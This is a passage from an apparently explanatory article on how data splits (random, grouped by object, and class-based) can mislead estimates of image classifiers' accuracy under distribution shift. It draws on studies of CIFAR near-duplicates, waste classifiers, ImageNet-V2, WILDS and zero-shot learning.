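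Shortcuts in the training data can bend the line relating the two accuracies, or even make it slope downward. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which 90% of the images belonged to a majority group and 10% to a minority. In one dataset, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. The relation between accuracy on the two groups was curved, and stronger shortcuts made it more curved. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

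Changing the proportions of two groups in the test data can reverse a ranking. In a small example, model A is right on 95% of the majority group and 60% of the minority group, and model B on 97% and 45%. On a random split with the original 90/10 mixture, B wins by 91.8% to 91.5%. If the two groups are equally common, A wins by 77.5% to 71%. Neither group is held out, since both were in the training data, so a random split can reveal the problem if the researcher reports accuracy for each group. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data negative, so that the most accurate model on familiar data is among the worst on shifted data.

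### Effective robustness

If better models usually do better on shifted data too, a new method can appear robust merely because it is more accurate in general. Effective robustness corrects for this by comparing a model with the trend line for ordinary models:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted from familiar accuracy

With the line above, a model with 90% familiar accuracy should reach 61% on shifted data. If it reaches 68%, its effective robustness is 7 points. A second model with 95% familiar accuracy and 74% on shifted data has an effective robustness of zero, but it is still the better choice for someone who only wants correct labels.

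A useless change can also raise effective robustness. Miller and colleagues note that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can lift it above the line. For the model with accuracies of 90% and 61%, replacing half of the answers with guesses among ten labels lowers accuracy to 50% on familiar data and 35.5% on shifted data. The line predicts only 16% on shifted data for a model with 50% familiar accuracy, so the altered model's effective robustness is almost 20 points. A claim of effective robustness therefore needs to include both accuracies.

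*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* presents one of the few methods that move a model above the line without extra training data. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, whereas a generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label. It then picks the label that makes the image most probable, after allowing for how common each label is. The image version uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to the test image, predicts that noise under each label in turn, and chooses the label with the smallest error. To predict the noise well, the network has to learn about the whole image, so it cannot rely on a single shortcut such as the background.

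The researchers trained these models from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30. The advantage on unseen subclasses was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. The scores for the ordinary networks, including those trained on attacked or altered images, come from the original BREEDS paper, so the two groups of models differ in training procedure as well as type. The diffusion model is also far larger, with 395 million parameters to ResNet-50's 26 million. Size alone probably does not explain the result, since larger ResNets performed little or no better on three other image datasets.

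The table compares the generative classifier with ordinary training on other benchmarks. It shows when the method with higher accuracy on a random split also has higher shifted accuracy. Depending on the benchmark, shifted accuracy means accuracy on the worst group, on a new hospital, or on the worst region in later years.

| Dataset | Ordinary, familiar | Generative, familiar | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
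|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Tissue images | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The method with higher familiar accuracy also has higher shifted accuracy on the first three datasets, but lower shifted accuracy on the last two. On CelebA, ordinary training is 1.2 points better on familiar accuracy but 19 points worse on the worst group. Generative classifiers are also slow. With two possible labels, the diffusion model must process each image 200 times.

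### When a random split is enough to choose a method

A random split is the right basis for choosing a method when the model will be used on the same mixture of subclasses it was trained on. The few-shot results show that researchers who choose by accuracy on new classes may reject the method that works best on classes seen in training.

When a model will be used on new subclasses, a random split is still useful for discarding weak candidates. This is safest when the candidates differ clearly in accuracy, share the same training and pretraining data, and will be used under a shift similar to one where accuracy on the two kinds of split is known to rise together. A developer can check for this pattern by testing a few strong and weak candidates on both kinds of split and plotting the results. The random split should include any perturbation that matters, because clean accuracy does not predict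 resistance to attack.

The developer needs a subclass hold-out to compare the remaining candidates, but that may not settle the choice either. In the running example, the difference between two models across 20 unseen subclasses had a standard error of about 3.6 points, so one model would have to lead by about 7.5 points for the developer to be confident that it is better on new subclasses in general. If the lead is smaller, the developer can test more subclasses or choose by cost and speed.

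## When does a random split overstate performance on new images?

A random split overstates performance on new images if it puts closely related pictures, such as two photographs of the same bottle, in both training and test data. In one study of waste classifiers, networks trained from scratch scored 15 to 19 points lower on unseen objects than on a random split. A random split can also overstate performance without any overlap if the new images are collected slightly differently. When researchers recreated the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, every model they tested did worse on the new images, although later work traced much of the ImageNet drop to how people had selected and labelled the new images.

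### Shuffled images can still be related

Shuffling makes images exchangeable but not independent. If ten video frames show the same dog in the same garden, a random split will usually put some of them in the training set and the rest in the test set. A model can then label the test frames by recognising the garden.

In *Refnd*, a paper on splitting biochemical data, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) describe such datasets as the result of two random draws. The first draw picks a group *g*, such as a family of related molecules, and the second picks several samples *x* from P(*x* | *g*). New data would normally come from new groups, but a random split mostly tests the model on groups that are also in training. With an 80/20 split, a test image from a group of *k* images has about a 1 − 0.2^(*k* − 1) chance of having another image from its group in training. That is 80% for pairs, 96% for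 groups of three and almost 100% for ten frames from one video.

When a dataset has several pictures of each object, the score from a random split is a fair estimate of accuracy on further pictures of the same objects. That suits a camera that checks the same museum pieces every night, but the score can be far too high for a machine that sorts new rubbish every day.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

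In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that closely resemble other images in those datasets. They trained a small network on each training set and used its features to find the most similar training image for every test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row did not match. Most matches came from the same camera shot with a change in colour, position or scale.

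The search found training-set duplicates for 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler's headline figures of 3.3% and 10% also count duplicates within the test sets. A ResNet-110 mislabelled only 2.9% of the duplicated CIFAR-100 images, compared with 26.1% of the full test set. If *d* is the share of test images with a duplicate in training, then

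overstatement = *d* × (accuracy on duplicates − accuracy on other images)

For this network, the overstatement is 8.9% × (97.1 − 71.7), or about 2.3 points.

Barz and Denzler also replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The error rates of six networks rose by an average of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 rose by 3.2 points, more than the 2.3 expected from removing duplicates, so the replacements were probably somewhat harder than the average test image. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two nearly tied networks changed places on CIFAR-10.

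Duplicates do not always matter this much. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing test images with near-copies in the pretraining data barely changed its results.

### Waste classifiers and unseen objects

Under a random split, photographs of one object from several angles can inflate test performance more than duplicate images do. For *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) collected 4,160 photographs of 172 objects in 23 classes of household and medical waste in Bangladesh. Each class had 5 to 10 objects. An object was either a single item, such as a syringe, or a set photographed together, such as a pile of peanut shells.

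They first split the photographs at random, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and test. As a result, photographs of 155 of the 172 objects appeared in both the training and test sets. They then divided the objects into five groups, or folds, keeping all photographs of an object together, and trained each model five times, testing it on a different fold each time. The table gives macro-F1, the average over the 23 classes of a score that both missed items and false alarms lower.

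| Model | Starting point | Random split | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Pretrained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| MobileViTv2 | Pretrained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| MobileNetV3-L | Pretrained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| MobileNetV3-L | From scratch | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| Small custom network | From scratch | 96.9% | 81.4% |

On the random split, the pretrained and from-scratch versions of MobileNetV3-L were only 1.8 points apart, which made pretraining look almost unnecessary. On unseen objects, the gap was 18.4 points. The two networks trained from scratch also missed 11% to 13% of the medical images when the objects were new, while the pretrained ones missed less than 1%. Because both network designs showed this failure, Jahan and colleagues attribute it to training from scratch on so few objects per class.

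Recognising familiar objects explains only part of the gap. The models tested on unseen objects had trained on about 138 objects, while those tested on the random split had trained on nearly all 172. This extra variety would probably have helped a little with new objects too.

All 23 classes appeared in both training and test, so this was not a class-based split, even with new objects in the test set. The problem is common in this field. Jahan and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of waste images and found that 20 had split the data by image, 9 did not describe the split, and the remaining study added a test set from a different day. None had split the data by object.

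### How to build a grouped split

A grouped split assigns all the images of one object, patient or video to the same side. Suppose the 500 beagle photographs in the running example show 50 dogs, ten photographs each. A grouped 80/20 split puts 40 dogs (400 photographs) in training and 10 dogs (100 photographs) in the test. Across 40 such breeds, the test has 4,000 photographs of only 400 dogs. If the model tends to get all of a dog's photographs right or all of them wrong, the standard error at 90% accuracy is close to 1.5 points, rather than the 0.47 points expected from 4,000 independent photographs.

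Groups of unequal size make it harder to balance the classes across folds. Jahan and colleagues sorted the objects in each class from the most photographs to the fewest and put the first five in separate folds. They then put each remaining object in the fold with the fewest photographs of that class. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled objects instead of photographs, which gave ConvNeXt-T an interval of 94.5% to 99.4%. A few difficult objects can greatly affect the results. All 11 pretrained models in the study mislabelled all seven photographs of one set of potato peelings.

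Validation data also need to be grouped by object. Jahan and colleagues chose training settings using 23 objects held out from the training folds. ConvNeXt-T's score on these objects fell from about 93% to 89% when training continued for too long, which suggests that the model was memorising the training objects. Validation with other photographs of the training objects might not have revealed this.

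If nobody recorded which images belong together, software can estimate the groups. Lavertu and colleagues link any two samples whose distance is below a threshold, then keep every chain of linked samples on one side of the split. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three stay together, even if A and C look different. Long chains can join most of a dataset into one group, so the program can cut them into smaller clusters and delete any training sample still linked to a test sample. Lavertu and colleagues tested this on peptides, not images, and it gave lower scores than a random split. With photographs, a threshold loose enough to link all poodles would turn the grouped split into a subclass hold-out.

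The way to check for duplicates also depends on the images. Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each file, finds only exact copies. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) tried a looser method, a perceptual hash, on children's chest X-rays. The hash reduces each image to a 64-bit code of its rough pattern of light and dark. It flagged about 93% of the test images as near-copies of training images, but nearly all of these were false alarms, because chest X-rays share the same layout. When they compared the pixels of small grey versions, no test image had a correlation of 0.98 or more with a training image, and only 14 of 624 reached 0.95. Someone should therefore look at a sample of the flagged pairs before deleting any images.

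### A shortcut that grouping does not remove

The same X-ray study found a different problem with random splits. Its dataset, a widely used public collection, has 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 test images, each labeled "normal" or "pneumonia". Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier using only properties of each image file, such as the image's width and height, the file size and the JPEG compression settings, without the pictures themselves.

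They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on normal and pneumonia images. Guessing gives 0.5. The file classifier scored 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation inside the training pool, but only 0.496 on the official test set after training on the pool. The normal and pneumonia files in the training pool evidently differed in how they were stored or processed, and that difference did not carry over to the test set.

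If a researcher pools all the images and splits them at random, the training and test data can share this difference, and a model may score well by detecting it. Splitting the images by patient would not help, because the difference appears across each label's files, not just one patient's. The official test set reveals the problem, even though it is not class-based and contains the same two labels as the training pool.

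This experiment shows what pooling and re-splitting could hide, but it does not measure how much the practice has inflated published results. Vangala and colleagues did not show that any neural network uses the file differences, which a network could detect only through traces in the pixels. They cite two earlier papers that pooled the images and reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%, while their own vision transformer reached 85.8% on the official test set. The models and training methods also differed, so the split may account for only part of the gap.

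### Testing whether two partitions differ

A partition classifier tests whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. Researchers train it to predict which set an image belongs to. If the sets are random samples from one source, it should do no better than chance on images held out from training.

Vangala and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 to compute features for every X-ray, then trained a linear classifier on those features. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

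| Sets compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Training pool and official test set, all images | 0.697 |
| Training pool and official test set, normal images | 0.898 |
| Training pool and official test set, pneumonia images | 0.664 |
| Training pool and official test set, set labels shuffled | 0.503 |
| The study's own training and validation sets, split by patient | 0.542 |

The last two rows are controls, and their values are close to 0.5. The official test set therefore differs from the training pool, especially in its normal images. Vangala and colleagues could not identify the cause, because the dataset does not record how or where each X-ray was taken.

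A random re-split would bring a partition classifier's AUROC close to 0.5 whatever shortcuts the data contain, so a low AUROC is not evidence that a model will work on images from elsewhere. The classifier can also miss differences that its features do not capture. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines image sets that researchers use to test whether a model trained on particular pictures. A neural network told two such sets apart with an AUROC of about 0.80, while a linear classifier that used only ten measurements of coarse and fine detail reached 0.996.

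### New test sets from the same sources

Even a well-grouped split tests a model only on images from the places and methods that produced the dataset. When Jahan and colleagues tested three pretrained models on 1,390 waste photographs from Dhaka, accuracy was 15 to 22 points lower than on unseen objects from the original collection, and none of the models recognised any of the Dhaka mango peel.

Some drop in performance is unsurprising when the new images come from a different city. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to collect new images while keeping everything else the same. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class, so that "airplane" again included many stealth bombers. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs uploaded to Flickr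 in a similar period to the originals and closely followed the original labelling instructions.

Accuracy on new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 models and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet models. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model lost about as much accuracy as expected from its score on the original test set, so its resistance to attack did not reduce the drop.

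Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. Write *A* for accuracy on the original test set, *A*′ for accuracy on the new one, and *T* and *T*′ for the model's true accuracy under the original and new collection processes. Then

*A* − *A*′ = (*A* − *T*) + (*T* − *T*′) + (*T*′ − *A*′)

Chance variation in the new test set explains at most about 1 point of the drop in accuracy for 10,000 images. Developers can also cause a drop by repeatedly choosing models by their score on the same test set. However, each point of progress on the old images came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If repeated model selection were the main cause, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to a difference between the two collections, although they could not rule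 out overfitting that affects all models equally.

Further checks on CIFAR-10 show that a random split can reveal little about how the original images differ from new ones. Recht and colleagues re-split the original images five times and retrained three models on each split. One network scored 93.5% to 94.0% on these splits, close to its 93.6% on the original test set, but only 84.9% on the new images. Near-duplicates explained little of this drop. By a broader definition than Barz and Denzler's, 8% of the original test images had near-copies in the training set, but removing them would lower a score of 93% by only 0.6 points. A classifier trained to tell the old test set from the new one did little better than guessing, with a best accuracy of 53.1% compared with 50% by chance.

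The new images did not seem harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were most difficult for the models, and their average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new ones.

### How selection affected the new ImageNet test

The ImageNet organisers paid online workers to pick the pictures that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick a picture is its selection frequency, and pictures with a high selection frequency tend to be clear and typical. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs.

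| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images' frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first set, known as ImageNet-V2, is the usual new test set. Its average selection frequency was slightly above the 71% measured for the original images, so its images should have been about equally easy.

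In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why the new pictures were not as clear as the ImageNet pictures they were matched with. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its score, the share of workers who said it fit its label, was partly luck. They compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. About one fair coin in 1,000 lands heads ten times in a row, so ten flips can't distinguish it from a rigged one. Similarly, some unclear Flickr pictures got high scores by luck and entered the new test set as matches for clear ImageNet pictures. The ImageNet pictures had already passed one round of selection, so their high scores were less often due to luck.

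A simple model in the paper shows how the bias depends on the number of workers, *n*:

share of the new set with the intended distribution = *n* / (*n* + *α* + *β*)

The rest of the set resembles the unfiltered Flickr pool, and *α* and *β* describe how clear the pictures in that pool are. If both equal 2, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear after all. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction also weakens the evidence against overfitting to the old test set. With it, each point of progress on the original images corresponded to 1.01 points on the new ones (± 0.09), so recent models no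 longer clearly gained more on the new images.

The correction may still be incomplete because the estimate does not account for some workers accepting more images than others. The original images had also passed two rounds of selection, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only one.

Part of the drop also comes from scoring. Many photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a laptop and a mouse, but ImageNet accepts only one label per image. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite an earlier estimate that 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones have more than one valid label. They tested 315 models with a score that compares an image's valid labels with the same number of the model's top predictions. On this score, the gap between the two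 test sets was substantially smaller. This reduction can't simply be added to the one found by Engstrom and colleagues, because workers may also be less likely to select a cluttered photograph for any one label.

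## When does a class-based split mislead?

A class-based split misleads when something other than unfamiliarity changes the score on the held-out classes. Those classes may be harder even for a model trained on them, the training set may be smaller, or the labels may make little visual sense. The score can also be too high if the network's pretraining data included the "unseen" classes. The result can also depend heavily on the baseline. In WILDS, a fairer baseline roughly halved the measured drop in performance on two tasks and increased it on another.

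### Held-out classes may simply be harder

The usual measure of loss is seen accuracy minus unseen accuracy. If huskies are hard to recognise even after training on them, part of that difference has nothing to do with their being new. To find out how much, a researcher trains a comparison model on images that include the held-out subclasses, then tests both models on the same new images of those subclasses:

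seen − unseen = (seen − comparison) + (comparison − unseen)

Suppose a model scores 90% on seen subclasses and 60% on held-out ones, while the comparison model scores 84% on the same held-out subclasses. Then about 6 points of the 30-point gap come from difficulty (90 − 84) and 24 from unfamiliarity (84 − 60).

Koh and colleagues rarely had enough data from the test groups to train a comparison model on those groups alone, so they mixed some of it into the original training data. The table shows the drop in accuracy, measured first against the original model's accuracy on familiar groups and then against the comparison model's accuracy.

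| Task | New in the test | Loss against familiar groups (points) | Loss against comparison model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wheat heads in photographs of fields | Continents | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | Years | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images | Experimental batches | 6.0 | 9.9 |

The wheat model, trained on European fields, scored 77.1% on other European photographs and 51.2% on fields in Australia and North America. The comparison model was trained on some of the non-European fields but still scored only 63.3% on them, so they were harder even with training on such fields. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads difficult to tell apart.

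Results for individual sites show both effects. At one site in Arizona, training on local photographs raised accuracy from 17.9% to 48.9%, but the model was still wrong about half the time. At a Canadian site, it raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 78.3%, so the original model had lost little accuracy from not having seen that site.

In the cell task, the familiar test images were harder because they included slightly more of a cell type that was difficult for the models. The usual measure therefore understated the loss.

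A loss can even go unnoticed without a comparison model. Koh and colleagues trained a language model to predict star ratings from reviews of four kinds of product. It scored 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, which was new to it. A model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing, which revealed a loss of 7.8 points that the first model's two scores didn't show.

The comparison matters less when a dataset has many groups and the test groups are chosen at random. Koh and colleagues skipped it for this reason with their 323 wildlife cameras. In the running example, which has 20 subclasses on each side, chance can still make one side noticeably harder. If a trained model's accuracy varies between subclasses with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference in average accuracy between two random groups of 20 has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

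### A smaller training set

The hold-out in the running example halves the training set, so a fair comparison model trains on 8,000 images, 200 from each of the 40 subclasses. The researcher then tests both models on the 6,000 images from the held-out subclasses that neither model trained on, 300 from each subclass.

Although the two training sets are the same size, the comparison model gets 200 images of each subclass instead of 400 and has to learn twice as many subclasses. It may therefore do worse on huskies than a model trained only on the held-out half, which would make the loss from unfamiliarity look too small. The swapped model in the four-cell design avoids this by training on 400 images of each held-out subclass, again 8,000 in total, which leaves 100 of each for the test.

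Removing subclasses also makes the training data less varied, which can lower accuracy on new subclasses even if the number of examples stays the same. In the review experiment, Koh and colleagues compared a model trained on four categories with one trained on the same number of reviews of books alone. The model trained on four categories was more accurate in 20 of 23 new categories, such as garden products (79.7% against 75.5%). After testing on held-out subclasses, a developer will often train the final model on all 40. That model would probably do somewhat better on a 41st subclass than the hold-out score suggests.

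For the tumour task, Koh and colleagues added images from one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training set, making it less than 2% larger. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Such a small increase in data could hardly explain the gain, which must come mainly from where the new images were taken.

### The choice of held-out classes

Two of a superclass's four subclasses can be held out in six ways, so the running example allows 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, splits. A paper usually reports results for one of them. Splits graded by difficulty show that the choice of split can change a score greatly, and a choice made without regard to difficulty can do the same.

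On the tumour data, the same models averaged 93.2% on familiar hospitals, 84.9% on one held-out hospital and 70.3% on another. The measured loss would therefore be about 8 or 23 points, depending on which held-out hospital a study had. Part of this difference is by design. Koh and colleagues chose the second hospital for the test because its images looked the most distinctive, and they used the first to decide when to stop training, which favours results on that hospital.

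WILDS selected its datasets partly because accuracy dropped on the new groups. It left out a dataset of photographs taken from cars, in which a model has to detect nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights. A model trained on New York streets scored 87.9% on other New York images and 86.9% on images from California. The average drop in accuracy across datasets chosen this way is weak evidence of how often new groups lower accuracy.

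The choice of subclass matters even in an ordinary split. He, Shen and Cui (2019), in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, picked one ImageNet subclass at random to represent each of ten animals, such as Labradors for "dog", and used ImageNet's own training and validation images. They measured the shift for each animal as the distance between the average features of its training and test images, scaled by how much the features vary. When they repeated this with other random subclasses, the shift for a given animal changed considerably. Some of the shift is due to chance, since two random samples never have exactly the same average. But animals with a larger shift also had higher error rates (correlation 0.95).

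### How many splits are enough?

The clearest evidence that class-based splits can mislead comes from research on detecting unknown classes. Researchers train a classifier on some of a dataset's classes, then test whether it can tell images of those classes from images of the rest. They usually average the results of three to five random class splits. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether so few splits are enough.

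One experiment consisted of 100 trials on each of five class splits of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Trials on the same split differed in their random seed, which determines the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and the division of images within each class. Scores varied between splits, as expected, but they also varied substantially between trials on the same split. Separating the two kinds of variation therefore requires repeating each split with several seeds.

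Next, they ran five detection methods 1,000 times on each of four datasets of colour images, with a new random class split each time. To imitate a typical paper, they drew five results per method, averaged them and recorded which method came first. They repeated the draw 10,000 times. Three methods usually beat the other two, but each of the three had a substantial chance of winning. On Tiny ImageNet, by one of the measures, every method, including the simple baseline, had more than a 15% chance of coming first, compared with 20% if the winner were picked at random.

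Five or fewer runs were enough to show a statistically significant difference between two methods in only six comparisons, and in some, even 1,000 runs were not enough. Kirchheim and colleagues used a test that treats the two methods' scores as unrelated, so a researcher who runs both methods on the same splits and analyses the differences may need fewer runs.

No fixed number of splits is right for every study. If the difference between two methods varies from split to split with a standard deviation of *s*, and its true average is *d*, then the number needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly

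number of splits = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

If *s* is 3 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 71 splits. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 8 by this formula, or 10 after allowing for the uncertainty in *s*. A few trial splits can give a first estimate of *s*.

More splits of one dataset cannot make up for a shortage of subclasses. By the earlier calculation, a single test on 20 subclasses has a standard error of about 4.5 points for the wider population of subclasses. Testing on all 40, either through many splits or by swapping the training and test halves of one split, reduces this to about 3.2 points at best, and reducing it further requires new subclasses.

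A class-based split can also miss the worst case. Kirchheim and colleagues trained classifiers on part of CIFAR-100 and tested them on the held-out classes and on images from outside the dataset. Photographs of house numbers were easier for the classifiers to detect than the held-out classes, but pure random noise tended to be harder.

### Labels that make the test unfair

A subclass hold-out assumes that someone who knows the training subclasses could reasonably label the new ones. WordNet's "covering" category breaks this assumption, since a model trained on roofs has no visual reason to give umbrellas the same label. Categories that are correct in other ways can have the same fault. Modern biology places dolphins in the same order as deer, so holding out dolphins would unfairly test a classifier trained on deer, cattle and camels.

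A comparison model does not reveal this problem. After training on umbrellas labelled "covering", it will label new umbrellas correctly, so the researcher will attribute the whole drop in accuracy to unfamiliarity. A human check, like the one for BREEDS, is more useful.

Images with more than one valid label can also inflate the measured drop in accuracy, because they can affect unseen subclasses more than seen ones. Consider a photograph of huskies pulling a sled, in a dataset with the labels "dog" and "vehicle". A model trained on huskies could learn that such pictures count as "dog", but a model trained without them has to guess which object the label refers to. Suppose 10% of test images are ambiguous, and the model picks the recorded label for 90% of them in seen subclasses but 50% in unseen ones. The ambiguity then adds 4 points to the measured drop. Accepting any valid label as correct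 removes those points.

### Tests that allow only new answers

Class-disjoint tests often let the model choose only among the test classes, as in ordinary zero-shot testing. This rules out the classes it was trained on, but a real user would rarely know that an animal is not one of those. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, measured how much this restriction helps on Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), a dataset of 50 kinds of animal. When the models could choose among all 50, the accuracy of a method called ALE on the new animals fell from 62.5% to 14.0%. The accuracy of another, GFZSL, fell from 63.8% to 2.5% because it assigned almost every new animal to a class from training.

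Researchers sometimes tune CLIP on half of a dataset's classes and test it on the other half. *Generate, Transduct, Adapt* (2025) reports that this tends to produce higher scores than testing on the full dataset, partly because the model has only half as many classes to choose from.

### Test classes in the pretraining data

Most zero-shot methods use features from a network already trained on labelled images, usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Xian and colleagues found that many supposedly new test classes were among those 1,000. In the standard split of the animal data, for example, the network had trained on labelled pictures of six of the ten test animals, including the leopard and the giant panda. Every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others.

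They therefore redrew the splits so that no test class appeared in ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average accuracy of the 13 methods they tested.

| Dataset | Test classes in ImageNet-1K, old split | Accuracy, old split | Accuracy, new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AWA2) | 6 of 10 | 69.3% | 53.0% |
| Everyday objects and animals (aPY) | 7 of 12 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 6 of 72 | 49.9% | 48.1% |
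| Birds (CUB) | 1 of 50 | 45.3% | 44.5% |

Accuracy fell by 16 points on the animals and hardly changed on the scenes and birds, where few classes had overlapped. The overlap had also helped some methods more than others. On the animals, individual methods lost between 6.5 and 28.4 points, and one called SYNC dropped from second place to seventh in the overall ranking.

The new splits also changed other things, so these differences don't cleanly measure what pretraining contributed. The aPY dataset had the second-highest overlap, yet nine of the 13 methods scored higher on its new split. They did so with fewer training images (5,932 instead of 12,695), so the new test classes were probably easier. A cleaner experiment would keep the same test classes and remove them from the pretraining data.

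One accidental comparison comes close to this. SYNC scored 59.1% on SUN with ImageNet features and 62.8% with features from a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs that shares classes with SUN's training and test sets. The overlap may account for only part of the 3.7-point difference, because a network trained on scenes would probably do better on new scenes too.

### What "unseen" means for models trained on web images

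Redrawing a split is possible when the pretraining data have 1,000 known classes. CLIP's pretraining images came with free-form text instead of a fixed list of classes, and they probably include almost every common object. Recent papers therefore use "unseen" in a weaker sense. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) calls a class unseen if the model gets no labelled examples of it. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) uses the term for classes that were not among the dataset's training classes.

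*Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* includes a test in which models outline objects in photographs after training on 15 of a dataset's 20 classes. A CLIP-based model scored 63.6% on the other five classes, measured by how well its outlines overlap the correct ones. The researchers credit CLIP's pretraining with giving it a concept-level understanding of objects. That may be right, but the score would also be high if the pretraining data contained many captioned pictures of those five classes.

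Some researchers have begun to check the pretraining data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) criticises earlier studies for not verifying that the combinations of objects in their tests were new to the model. CLIP models did consistently well on the paper's own curated test sets, and their performance was closely linked to frequencies in the pretraining data. This is evidence that CLIP can handle new combinations of familiar things, which is easier than recognising a kind of thing absent from its pretraining data.

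Xian and colleagues argue that pretraining on the test classes makes a class-based test invalid. They count computing the features as part of training, so a class used to train the feature network is not unseen, however the researcher later divides the dataset. This is hard to dispute if the claim being tested is that a model can recognise kinds of thing absent from all its training.

The opposing argument is that the test should match how people use these models. A shop that sorts its product photographs with CLIP chose the model for its broad pretraining, and wants to know how accurate it is without labelling any photographs itself. Removing every class in CLIP's pretraining data would leave a test of obscure objects that few users care about. Jaeger and colleagues' pretrained transformer still had a large drop in accuracy on Entity-13, so earlier exposure to the classes does not make the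 test trivial.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. The shop's score predicts accuracy on its future products well only if those products are as common on the web as the ones in the test. Suppose a pretrained model scores 85% on the 20 held-out subclasses of the running example. If 12 of them appear in its pretraining data and it scores 95% on those, it scores only 70% on the other eight. The shop could then expect about 95% for ordinary lamps and perhaps 70% for a design released last week.

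Reporting the two groups separately is therefore more informative than discarding the exposed classes or ignoring the exposure. Separate reporting requires access to the pretraining data. Subclasses missing from the web may also be harder for other reasons, so a comparison model is useful here too. If the pretraining data are secret, a researcher can collect images of things that did not exist when the model was trained, such as new car models. Testing the same pretrained model before and after further tuning is enough to measure the effect of that tuning alone, as in the control for the adversarial experiments with CLIP.
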